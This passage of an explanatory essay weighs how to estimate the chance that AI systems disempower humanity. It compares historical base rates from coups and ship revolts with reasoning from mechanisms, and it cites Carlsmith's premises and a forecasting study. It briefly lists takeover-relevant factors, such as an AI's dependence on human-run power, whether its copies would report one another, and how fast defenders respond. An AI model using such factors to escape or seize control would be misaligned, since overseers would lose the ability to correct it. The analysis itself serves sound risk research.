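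Given the historical rates, people with very high or very low estimates for Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise should justify them. Kokotajlo's 95% is far higher than the success rate of coups by armed officers who already work inside the state, so he needs strong reasons to think that AI systems would do much better. Thorstad's 0.5% is lower than the success rate of captives who rebelled on slave ships. He could reply that permanent control of the world is much harder to achieve than control of a ship, but then his estimate depends heavily on how much harder it is.

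### The case for reasoning from mechanisms

A success rate has many causes, and some of them may be absent in a new case. The engineers who designed the first large iron bridges could not learn much from how often stone bridges had collapsed, so they had to consider the weight of the bridge and the strength of the iron. For AI, we can similarly ask whether a system needs people to run its power supply, whether its copies would report one another, and how quickly defenders would respond. Developers can test some of these things and change others.

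Reasoning about causes can also go wrong. Scotland's Tay Bridge collapsed in a gale in 1879, partly because its designer had not properly allowed for wind. Engineers at the time understood forces fairly well, while nobody has a comparable theory of contests between people and AI systems. Yudkowsky prefers this approach but expects it to produce only weak and vague predictions.

An estimate built from causes also depends on how many steps someone divides the problem into. If each step has an 80% chance, four steps have a 41% chance of all happening and eight have a 17% chance. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises will tend to lower the overall probability. He also notes that an AI catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, which would make his estimate too low.

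People who have thought carefully about these causes still disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Such groups might make more progress on narrower questions that evidence could settle, such as how long a data centre could run without human technicians.
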